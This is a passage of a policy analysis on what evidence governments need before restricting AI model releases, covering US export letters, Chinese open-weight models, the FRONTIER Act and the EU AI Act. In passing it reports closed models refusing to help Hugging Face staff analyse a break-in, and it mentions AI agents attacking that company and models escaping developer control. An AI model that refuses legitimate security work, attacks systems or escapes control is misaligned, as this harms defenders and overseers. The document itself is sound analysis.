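The bureau sends "is-informed" letters fairly regularly and keeps them private. They usually notify an exporter of chips or chipmaking equipment that it needs a licence to deal with specific customers who may be involved in developing weapons of mass destruction, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). Making such a letter public would warn the customer. The letter to Anthropic applied to every foreigner, so there was no particular suspicious customer to avoid warning.

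Critics object that such letters let officials avoid having their evidence tested. Just Security complained that private, one-off directives keep industry and the public from knowing what threat the government is addressing, and that nobody knew why the government had singled out Anthropic. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, objected that the government now makes major policies through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but under a statutory process that is transparent and "grounded in technical facts".

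Kessler replied that the government makes its own assessments of advanced models. He confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order and said none had to, because the process for these letters differs from the licence process. When a Republican member raised the bureau's focus on enforcement over rulemaking, Kessler answered that more regulation does not necessarily mean more national security.

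Kessler could have given better arguments for acting by letter. A jailbreak can be used the day someone discovers it, while a public rule can take months. Publishing the method would also teach it to everyone who wanted to misuse the model. These are good reasons to issue an order quickly and to keep some details from the public. They don't explain why Anthropic, which had to repair the fault, should have received only spoken evidence, as it says it did. They also don't explain why Congress could not examine the tests in private, as the four House members had offered to do.

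In another case from the same year, a court reviewed the government's evidence. In February and March 2026, the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products. Anthropic sued, and the government had to submit the record behind its decision. "The record is slim," the judge wrote that September in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The export order rested on different laws and perhaps on much better evidence, but a judge may never need to examine that evidence if the only claim is that the department exceeded its powers.

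The letters also affect companies that never receive one. A congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer take part in a voluntary programme. Kessler answered that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models. A developer that believes him may delay a release if an official asks, and then the government doesn't have to show its evidence even to the developer.

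### From closed models to open ones

American export officials acted in 2025 on a forecast of what models might do, and in 2026 on an undisclosed judgement about one model. They did not require an identified attacker in either case. So governments do not always need a specific threat before they use export controls to restrict technology.

Supporters of limits on open weights can't simply apply this low standard of evidence, because a mistaken licence requirement usually burdens a company less than a ban on publishing. A chip company that cannot sell to one country can still sell at home and to other countries. Anthropic got its models back within weeks. But the developer of an open model cannot publish weights for Americans only, so a rule against letting foreigners have them would amount to a ban on publication. If weights are speech, that ban would also be a prior restraint, which courts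 allow only on much stronger evidence.

The exclusion for published technology may not protect a planned release. Suppose the bureau wrote to the developer of Alder, the imaginary coding model, the day before the developer planned to publish the weights. Officials could argue that the weights were still private and that posting them would send them to foreign military intelligence. The developer would reply that section 734.7 exists to let people publish unclassified technology without asking permission. The June letter did not raise this question, because Anthropic had no plan to publish anything.

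The department could also amend the regulations so that the exclusion no longer applied to the weights of certain models, much as it once kept control of encryption code that people posted online. ECRA would not require the department to identify an attacker first. Whether such a control would keep the capability from anyone depends on what developers in other countries publish.

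## Is a limit justified if similar models are released elsewhere?

Suppose the American government stops the release of Alder, the imaginary model that broke into a practice hospital network, and a foreign company publishes an equally capable model a week later. Alder's developer loses its freedom to publish and its customers lose a useful tool, but hospitals are no safer because an extortion gang can download the foreign model instead. Opponents of limits argue that a restriction on liberty is unjustified if, like this one, it protects nobody.

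Better evidence about Alder does not answer this futility objection. Even if Alder took over the network in all 20 attempts and the police knew which gang was waiting for the model, the limit would be useless if the gang had an equal substitute. But the objection also requires evidence that a substitute exists or will soon, and that the people who would misuse Alder could get it and run it. The claim that China will publish an equal model anyway is also a general forecast.

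R Street Institute's *Model Panic* asks whether restricting access to one provider controls a capability or only "who can use it easily". Limiting easy use is a weaker form of control, but it could still matter if many would-be attackers give up when a tool is hard to get.

### How far behind the open models are

The substitutes would mostly be Chinese. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face between February 2025 and February 2026, and American models 36.5 per cent, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. In August 2026, 60 per cent of American traffic on the marketplace OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese (Uren, 2026). Many companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap. These figures measure popularity, but the futility objection depends more on who publishes the most capable open models.

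On 20 November 2026, two House committees published the results of that investigation, which they had begun in April. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) covers the origin and training of Chinese open-weight models and their use in American products. In the foreword, the chairmen of the Select Committee and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) write that American government testers found a model from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, to be the most capable open model so far at cyberattacks. They add that an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete attacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview, which had seemed too dangerous for general release only five months earlier.

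The chairmen conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. But five months is not much less than six, and the comparison came from an American developer, which may have been judging a competitor. Other estimates are similar. In May, CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about eight months behind the best models, and in July it judged GLM-5.2 comparable to an American model about six months older, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. The Manhattan Institute reports that AISI put the lag on cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. AISI's range covers work such as finding software flaws and breaking into web applications, so it may not hold for biology.

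The delay from a limit also depends on how good the withheld model is, so it can be shorter than the lag. Keeping Alder's weights private might delay an equal open model by four to seven months if Alder were as good as the best closed models, but not at all if it only matched Zhipu's latest model. Uren says that Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab all publish open models but that the Chinese ones are better. An American limit on models like the ones these three companies publish would therefore cause little delay in late 2026. The delay would be longer if an American company decided to publish something close to its best closed model.

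### What a few months are worth

Delaying a model's release helps most against attacks on software, because defenders can use the time to fix the flaw the attacker needs. Suppose Alder finds a flaw in a program that 1,000 hospitals use. The program's maker issues a patch at once, and each month 15 per cent of the hospitals still without the patch install it. If Alder's developer publishes the weights immediately, all 1,000 hospitals are exposed. If it waits five months, about 444 are still exposed (1,000 × 0.85⁵).

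The 444 hospitals may be the ones with the fewest technical staff, so the delay is far from full protection. It also helps only if somebody uses Alder to look for flaws during that time, so software makers need early access. The next model will find flaws that Alder missed, so defenders need a head start each time.

A few months help much less against a pandemic. Companies that make DNA to order could tighten their customer screening in that time, but developing a vaccine and building factories to produce it usually take longer, and many people then have to be vaccinated. It is hard to think of anything victims of fake sexual images could do to prepare.

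Delaying a release has some value even if nobody uses the time to prepare, because the danger starts later. Suppose a release carries the risk in Case B above (300 expected deaths) every year. Postponing it by five months avoids about 125 expected deaths. The public also loses five months of whatever good the model would have done, and a government has to count both effects.

### Where the law can still reach

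Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wants the government to test open and closed models alike and ban those that fail. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) acknowledges that many people think such a ban is unenforceable. He quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that people share published weights around the world within minutes, so a ban would stop only legitimate Americans.

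MacCarthy replies that an attacker has to get the weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run the model on servers from a company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law can reach all of these companies. He compares Peng's argument to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments still ban guns, child sexual abuse images and copyright infringement, although some people break those laws. He expects a ban to push dangerous models into the same underground markets as stolen credit cards, where ordinary companies would not want to look for them.

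How well this works depends on the attacker. Kimi K3 needs expensive hardware, so a small-time extortionist would probably have to rent servers, and an American cloud company could refuse him. A better-funded gang could rent servers abroad. MacCarthy accepts that offshore companies and customers are the main gap in enforcement.

His analogies are also weaker than they seem. A gun law that disarms half of a country's would-be killers may prevent many deaths, because each killer needs his own gun. A ban that stops half of all would-be bioterrorists still leaves the other half, and one of them may be enough to start a pandemic. Laws against abuse images do some good even while copies survive, because they protect the children in the images, who are wronged again whenever somebody looks, but a stored copy of Alder does not in itself wrong anyone. And keeping ordinary companies away from a banned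 model is mostly a drawback of the ban, since it was not meant to stop them.

MacCarthy's point about platforms and cloud companies is stronger than the analogies, and some opponents of restriction would agree with part of it. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) urges the government to drop export controls that don't achieve their aims, but argues that the firms that provide access to models are often best placed to deal with misuse.

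Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, takes a position between Peng's and MacCarthy's. Although he accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, he argues that export controls can still work, "but only at the right chokepoints". On this view, a control that cannot retrieve a published file may still affect something an attacker or a foreign developer needs, so it is a mistake to ask whether export controls in general are futile.

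The American rule of November 2026 on Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips cannot affect a model that is already public, but it may slow the training of the next one. That would lengthen China's lag and make a limit on American releases more useful. As of October, the largest Chinese training runs had used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold in the old American rule on weights, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). But *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a congressional commission, finds that China's open ecosystem has let its laboratories stay close to the best models despite the shortage of computing power. Chip controls may therefore delay Chinese models less than the difference in computing power suggests.

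The House committees made 12 recommendations, which include support for American open models, better tracking of Chinese ones and limits on the use of Chinese models. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Such a rule can protect against hidden defects even if the models are available elsewhere, because a water company that doesn't run a model avoids its defects. But the Manhattan Institute, which is wary of Chinese models, says there is no public evidence that a state has planted a backdoor in one, and Uren calls the committees' account of the security risks "a bit handwavy".

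### When defenders lose the model too

A ban on use doesn't stop a criminal who has his own copy of the model, as Amodei pointed out in July. If the signatories of Nvidia's open letter are also right that defenders need equally capable models, a badly designed ban does more harm than good, because only people who obey the law will stop using the model.

Hugging Face's experience in July 2026 supports the signatories. The Manhattan Institute reports that AI agents, later traced to OpenAI, attacked the company, and that Hugging Face's staff finished analysing the break-in with GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, on their own servers after closed models refused to help. An American ban on Chinese models would have taken that option away without stopping the attack, which did not come from a Chinese model. A ban could exempt security teams, but they would need the exemption in place before an emergency.

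In late September and early October, intruders breached several of South Korea's largest banks within days of one another. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. If the reports are right, the attack comes closer to documented harm from an open-weight model than the earlier cases of cybercrime, though the evidence is weaker if the attacker used a service that somebody could have cut off rather than a downloaded copy. The attack would also support the futility objection, because an American limit on American releases would not have kept a Chinese model from the attacker.

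Just Security warns that shutting down open-weight development in the United States would probably not slow China's progress and would push users in other countries towards Chinese models. This is a good argument against ending American releases altogether, but a weaker one against holding back a few models for a few months, since most universities and small businesses could keep using the others.

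### Countries that wait for each other

If one country's restraint achieves little while others publish, each country can use the others as an excuse to publish too. Suppose the United States and China would each gain 3 units from publishing a dangerous model, through sales and influence. Each would lose 4 if either published, because criminals would use the model to attack both. Suppose also, as in the futility objection, that a second release does no further damage.

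| | China holds back | China publishes |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | US 0, China 0 | US −4, China −1 |
| **US publishes** | US −1, China −4 | US −1, China −1 |

A country does better by publishing if it expects the other to publish (−1 rather than −4), but by holding back if it trusts the other to hold back (0 rather than −1). With these invented numbers, the futility objection is correct about either country acting alone but wrong about the two acting together. The obstacle to acting together is that neither has assurance that the other will hold back.

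Assurance that others will hold back is not always enough. If the loss were 2 instead of 4, each country would gain by publishing whether or not the other did, and countries that publish nothing would bear much of the harm. A government that cares more about exports than safety therefore has a reason to free-ride by taking the customers that more careful countries give up.

An article in Lawfare rejects the assumption that the United States cannot risk regulating AI because China will not. China's position is less settled than this implies. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping called for both openness in AI and "security and controllability", and Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government had not yet decided how to balance them.

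On 16 October, two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on AI. Companies would need a licence to export a model's core technology, including its weights, if the model had at least 2 trillion parameters, took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, or ranked among the world's best. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, reports that the draft would ban the export of AI with powerful hacking abilities, such as a high success rate at writing and running malicious code, unless it was already public. According to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), the Commerce Ministry cited the risk that non-state actors would attack critical infrastructure, a reason American officials might also have given.

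China's draft export rules may change little. They promise streamlined procedures, such as automatic licences, for open-source exports, and Colville asks whether these will be extra paperwork or a new means of control. ChinaTalk points out that developers have an incentive to publish large models before the rules take effect, or to design models just under the size threshold. The public consultation ran until 15 November, and Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, stresses that the rules were not final. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing was showing that it could stop the flow of models, but was not yet doing so. DeepSeek's promise in December to confirm a margin of safety before publishing its most dangerous models is another sign that foreign substitutes may not always be available. If China did hold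 back its best hacking models, an American limit on similar ones would be much more useful.

In August, MacCarthy proposed that the two governments negotiate such limits. He noted that they already cooperate against child-abuse networks and online scam centres, and thought they could also cooperate against cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control if the aims were narrow and technical. He also wanted all models to pass American safety tests before entering the American market, which would give Chinese developers a reason to comply. They already sell through American cloud services, so the threat of losing access to that market would have some influence on them, though less on a developer willing to give its weights away.

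After a September summit between Trump and Xi, the American government announced a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue, with another exchange due by November. The channel could help the two countries respond to an attack and avoid wrongly blaming each other, but it would not by itself commit either to withhold model weights.

An agreement on releases would be easier to monitor than one on secret research, because anyone can see when a company publishes a model. The two governments could agree on a common test for hacking ability and a minimum delay for models found too capable, so that software makers in both countries would have time to fix their software. They would still have to deal with leaks and anonymous uploads. They could not recall weights already in circulation, and a capable developer in a third country could publish during the delay.

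## What evidence do current and proposed AI rules demand?

If the United States and China agreed to hold back certain models, each would need a domestic rule for deciding which ones. In early December 2026, no American law written for AI let an official stop a company from publishing weights, whatever tests of the model showed. European officials have that power on paper, and members of Congress have proposed several versions of it. The rules and proposals differ in what triggers a limit, who must prove that the trigger has been met, to what standard, who decides, and whether they cover open-weight models.

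### The plan of 2024

In October 2023, President Biden ordered a study of open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, reported in July 2024. NTIA's *Policy Approaches* compares three options and finds drawbacks in each. Restricting weights could slow safety research and drive talent abroad. Monitoring the models would be expensive. Accepting or promoting openness would leave the government with little understanding of the dangers.

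NTIA chose monitoring over restrictions because, according to its *Recommendations*, the evidence on marginal risk was not enough to justify restrictions or to conclude that they would never be justified. A ban would also have prevented some of the research that could settle whether restrictions are justified.

Under NTIA's proposal, officials would choose early-warning indicators for each danger, a threshold for each indicator, and possible responses. They would then collect evidence and act if a threshold was crossed. For hacking, an indicator might be how far the best closed model gets through a practice network. When a closed model crossed the threshold, officials would have until an open model caught up to decide what to do. NTIA called this interval the "policymaking runway". AISI estimates that it is now four to seven months for cyber tasks, which is very little time to pass a law.

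NTIA thought the government should restrict access to weights only if there is "significant evidence of risk" and the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefits. This standard puts the burden of proof on the government but does not require an identified attacker or documented harm.

President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, according to the legal news site Mondaq. His July 2025 plan called on developers to make open models freely available, Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025) reports. Some of the evidence-gathering survived, since CAISI later tested GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. But Associated Press' *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca* describes CAISI as weak. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and has no permanent head. In August, members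 of Congress began asking why it had suddenly stopped publishing its safety reports. There is no public sign that officials ever set NTIA's thresholds for open models.

The table compares that plan with the main rules and proposals as they stood in early December 2026. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state laws, and the four entries below them are bills or drafts for Congress.

| Rule or proposal | What triggers a limit | Who must prove it | Standard | Who decides | Open weights covered? |
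|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA plan (2024) | An indicator crosses a threshold | Government | "Significant evidence of risk" | Federal officials | Yes |
| US order and framework (2026) | Nothing, as testing is voluntary | Nobody | None for a limit | Developer | Reportedly not |
| EU AI Act | Duties: training above 10²⁵ operations. Restriction: a need for one | Developer, to escape the duties; Commission, to restrict | "Necessary and appropriate" for a restriction | European Commission, then EU courts | Yes, if the risk is systemic |
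| California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act | No power to stop a dangerous release | Nobody | None for a limit | Developer | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations |
| Senate draft | Officials judge a model unsafe | Partly the developer | Undecided | Government, then a court | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk" | Commerce secretary | Written finding of a foreseeable, material risk | Commerce secretary, then a court | Yes, above 10²⁶ operations |
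| Anthropic's draft | Foreseeable, near-term risk of catastrophe | Commerce Department | Enough to persuade a judge | Federal judge | Apparently |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A system causes a catastrophic incident | Unclear | Unclear | Homeland security secretary | Unclear |
| Developers' own practice | Tests cannot rule out a dangerous capability | Developer | Danger ruled out | Developer | Varies |

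### Voluntary testing in Washington

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, sets up a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Under the order, none of this authorises a mandatory licence for publishing or releasing a model.

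A developer can therefore decline the test, and a bad result gives officials no new power over the release. But the disclaimer applies only to that section of the order, so it did not prevent the Commerce Department from using export law against Anthropic ten days later. The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Those prosecutions require evidence about a particular person but no measurement of the model.

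The White House completed the detailed framework in August without publishing it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*, it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and it defines neither term clearly. Excluding open models removes the test where it would be most useful, because a company can still change or switch off a closed model if testers find a problem after launch.

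*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials were already considering extending the White House's AI testing framework to open models when they briefed companies on 4 August. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. No later report confirms that it did. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so officials could have changed it without telling the public.

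Extending the framework to American open models would still leave out most of the strongest open models. Joseph Hoefer, who works on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen". It depends on cooperation, and Chinese companies have little reason to give American intelligence agencies early access to their models.

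The one-page accord that Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September is voluntary too. The companies agreed to internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then test the model, assess and reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. To avoid these duties, a developer that considers its large model harmless has to give the European Commission substantiated arguments. A general forecast that bigger training runs produce more dangerous models is thus enough to impose the duties.

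The Act exempts open models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. ChinaTalk estimates that the largest Chinese training runs use about twice the Act's computing threshold for systemic risk, but far less than the 10²⁶ operations that American legislators generally use as a threshold.

Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can call for safeguards if its own evaluation of a model raises "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if this is "necessary and appropriate", and fine a developer that refuses. The Act's wording is vaguer for this harsher measure, though a court would probably insist that a restriction be proportionate. The Commission could meet either standard with measurements of a model's capabilities, without identifying an attacker. But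 developers do not need permission to publish, so the Commission would have to act before release to keep the weights from spreading. A later recall might remove them from hosting sites, but not from the machines of people who had already downloaded them.

Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Its signatories promise to release a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable, with a margin for uncertainty. This is close to requiring proof of safety, but the developer makes the first judgement. Meta, then the best-known American publisher of open weights, refused to sign in 2025.

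California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Their main duties fall on developers with revenues above $500 million, which must publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. Both laws apply to open-weight models, but neither lets the state stop a release because the model is dangerous.

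In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the law close to California's.

These state laws can still restrain a developer indirectly. Suppose a company promises in its published framework not to release any model that completes a certain simulated attack. If it releases one anyway, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. But the company decides what to promise, and it may rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons.

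### How imminent is an "imminent catastrophic risk"?

The most detailed proposal for stopping a model is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer of 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development, deployment or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk" (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

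The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives help with a weapon that is not publicly available, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

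The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, so the risk must be near even if the deaths would come much later. *Brandenburg* was stricter because it required the crime itself to be close. Suppose the developer of Rowan, the imaginary model that helped beginners make a harmless virus, planned to publish it next week. The secretary could call the risk impending even if the police knew of no attacker. The developer could reply that a laboratory exercise does not make 50 deaths foreseeable. The definition doesn't set the probability at which a risk becomes material, so a court might have to choose one.

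Alder would be harder to stop, because a gang could use it to rob one hospital after another without any single incident causing 50 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Fake sexual images, the best-documented harm from open models, would almost never reach that threshold.

The bill also contains a test of marginal risk, which excludes information that is available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A chatbot that repeats a textbook therefore creates no catastrophic risk under the bill, but one that repeats information available only from an older open model still might. This would keep each new release from raising the baseline for judging later models. The exclusion is hard to reconcile with another provision, which counts weapons assistance only if it "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that help from a model anyone can download is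 already public.

The procedure would give developers some protection against a hasty mistake. The secretary could issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to a federal court in Washington. These limits would prevent an official from simply holding up a release indefinitely, which Judge Fletcher complained the encryption rules allowed.

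The bill covers open models because it treats making a model available for copying as deployment. Releasing the weights of an existing model can also count as a substantial modification that requires a new risk assessment. In practice, though, many open models would fall outside the bill, including the Chinese ones if ChinaTalk's estimate is right.

Even for a larger model, the secretary might learn of the danger too late, because a developer may publish its report on the model's risks on the day of release. Independent assessors would have to warn the secretary of an imminent risk within 72 hours, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire them. Developers that had spent at least $1 billion would generally have to report catastrophic risks themselves. A smaller company could post its weights before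 any official knew there was a risk to examine.

### Who should order the halt?

Anthropic has shown members of Congress a draft bill with a similar harm threshold but a different decision-maker. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model foreseeably threatened, in the near term, to kill or seriously injure over 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. That risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model, and no other agency could suspend it.

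Baker Botts, a law firm, notes that none of the incidents the leading laboratories have disclosed caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A request under the draft could still succeed, because the government would need to show a risk, not documented harm. But the risk might be harder to prove, since a judge would have no earlier disaster to compare it with.

Anthropic has an interest in this design because it lost access to its own models in June on the basis of a letter. Requiring a judge's order need not be slow. In the hydrogen bomb case, the government got a temporary order the day after it sued. The main difference from the FRONTIER Act is that officials would have to show their evidence to someone outside the executive branch before the halt rather than after.

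Baker Botts mentions no exemption for open weights, and Amodei had called in July for testing both open and closed models. But the framework behind the draft covers a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. It would not cover a small company with an unusually dangerous model.

Senators were working on a different approach in September. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that their draft would require developers to design models with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain unsafe models, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to request proof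 that developers are taking reasonable steps.

The proposal discussed in the Senate would put part of the burden on developers, who would have to show their precautions before officials had shown any danger. Proving that precautions are reasonable is still easier than proving that a model is safe. For an open model, developers would have to take these precautions before publication, and they might include a test like the one in which OpenAI trained gpt-oss to misbehave. The senators had published no text and had not agreed on how much power the government should have. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

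### A switch that nobody can reach

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) says the act would require covered companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their AI systems. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents, which makes this the closest of these proposals to requiring documented harm.

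Waiting for an incident makes some sense when a company runs the model on its own servers, because shutting it down can at least prevent another incident. It makes little sense for open weights, because the developer cannot switch off other people's copies. If the bill covers open models without an exception, the duty to keep a shutdown switch could amount to a ban on publishing them. The government would then need documented harm to shut down a closed model, but would need no evidence about a particular open model to block its publication.

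The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would restrict AI on the basis of a forecast. It would prohibit releasing superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to get into secured systems without authorisation. Kimi K3 has already broken through a simulated corporate network, so it matters a great deal whether a model has to meet every criterion or only one.

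The Manhattan Institute proposes an incentive rather than a prohibition. Laboratories want an exemption from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. Under the proposal, they would get it if they agreed to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, once those models pass independent risk evaluations. The evaluation requirement would apply only to developers that accepted the exemption.

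### After the November elections

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The FRONTIER Act was pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*, and had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless both chambers pass it first, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it.

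Democrats then take control of both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. The original bill would override state laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act on the subjects it covers, but the new version would reportedly override only less stringent ones. It would also reportedly expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. The report mentions no change to the power to suspend a model.

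Trump has bristled at anything that might hinder the industry, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). If he vetoed a bill and every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override him. They may get some Republican support. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until January, hopes the parties can find common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

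### When developers cannot rule it out

Companies have sometimes restricted their own models on weaker evidence than most of these proposals would require from a government. In May 2025, Anthropic released its closed model Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than any of its earlier models. It had not established that Opus 4 could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, but it applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a beginner cause severe harm.

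The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues left it unclear whether AI helps beginners. Its results could neither rule out nor prove a doubling of beginners' success. They would therefore lead to safeguards under the companies' standard, which requires the developer to rule out a doubling, but to an unrestricted release if the government had to prove one.

Following the stricter standard is a fairly small burden for the developer of a closed model. Filters block some harmless questions, but the company can relax them when better tests are available. Open weights come without such filters, so a developer that can't rule out a dangerous capability may have no effective safeguard except withholding the weights.

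OpenAI avoided that choice with gpt-oss because its advisers concluded that even the deliberately altered model did not reach "High". DeepSeek's promise to confirm a margin of safety is stricter than anything American law requires. Each company wrote its own standard, judged the results, and can change its policy before its next release.

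## Who should have to prove what before a release?

Tests will often leave the danger of a release uncertain, so whoever writes the rule has to decide whether that uncertainty should count for or against the developer. Anthropic and OpenAI treated missing evidence as a reason for extra safeguards, but under most of the proposed American laws, missing evidence would favour the developer.

### Publish unless there is good evidence of danger

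*Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, argues for openness by default. Its author warns of "digital feudalism": if open models always stay behind the best closed ones, every hospital, small business and public agency will have to rent its most capable AI from a few large companies, without being able to inspect or change it. A hospital that has a model's weights can check the model for hidden faults before relying on it, and can retrain it for its own work.

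Because these losses are close to certain and the catastrophe is a guess, the author wants regulators to consider how confident they can be in their estimates of a risk, as well as its probability and severity. Under this test, a government could restrict a powerful open model only if the evidence reached a minimum level of confidence, the risk was unacceptable even after counting the benefits, and no less restrictive measure would reduce it enough. Many alternatives exist because a criminal usually needs more than a model. Banks can block payments, software companies can repair flaws, and firms that make DNA can refuse suspicious orders.

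One could add that mistaken restrictions are hard to notice. A clinic that would have built a better diagnostic tool from a withheld model doesn't know what it has missed, so it never complains. Officials also expect more blame for a disaster they allowed than for a cure they delayed. A high standard of proof for restrictions helps correct for both problems.

The position depends on evidence that goes out of date quickly. In August 2025, the essay said that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. Less than a year later, testers watched Kimi K3 take over a simulated company network. Governments make food companies and power stations meet safety rules before anyone has been hurt, and people's claim to groceries doesn't give a company the right to sell them untested. This weakens the essay's argument that nobody would accept restrictions on groceries or electricity without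 specific and compelling evidence of harm.

The author accepts something similar for AI. If necessary, governments could require developers of the most advanced models to get outside evaluations before release, share the findings with a body such as CAISI or AISI, and record their reasons for publishing. So even this defender of openness would accept the mildest limit without an identified attacker.

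### Keep the weights private until the developer shows they are safe

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Brussels-based Centre for Future Generations, puts the burden of proof on the developer. It recommends releasing a model openly only if there is credible evidence that its risks can be effectively reduced. The developer could present this evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that supports a precise claim with tests. The claim might be that no beginner could use the model to make any virus on a given list.

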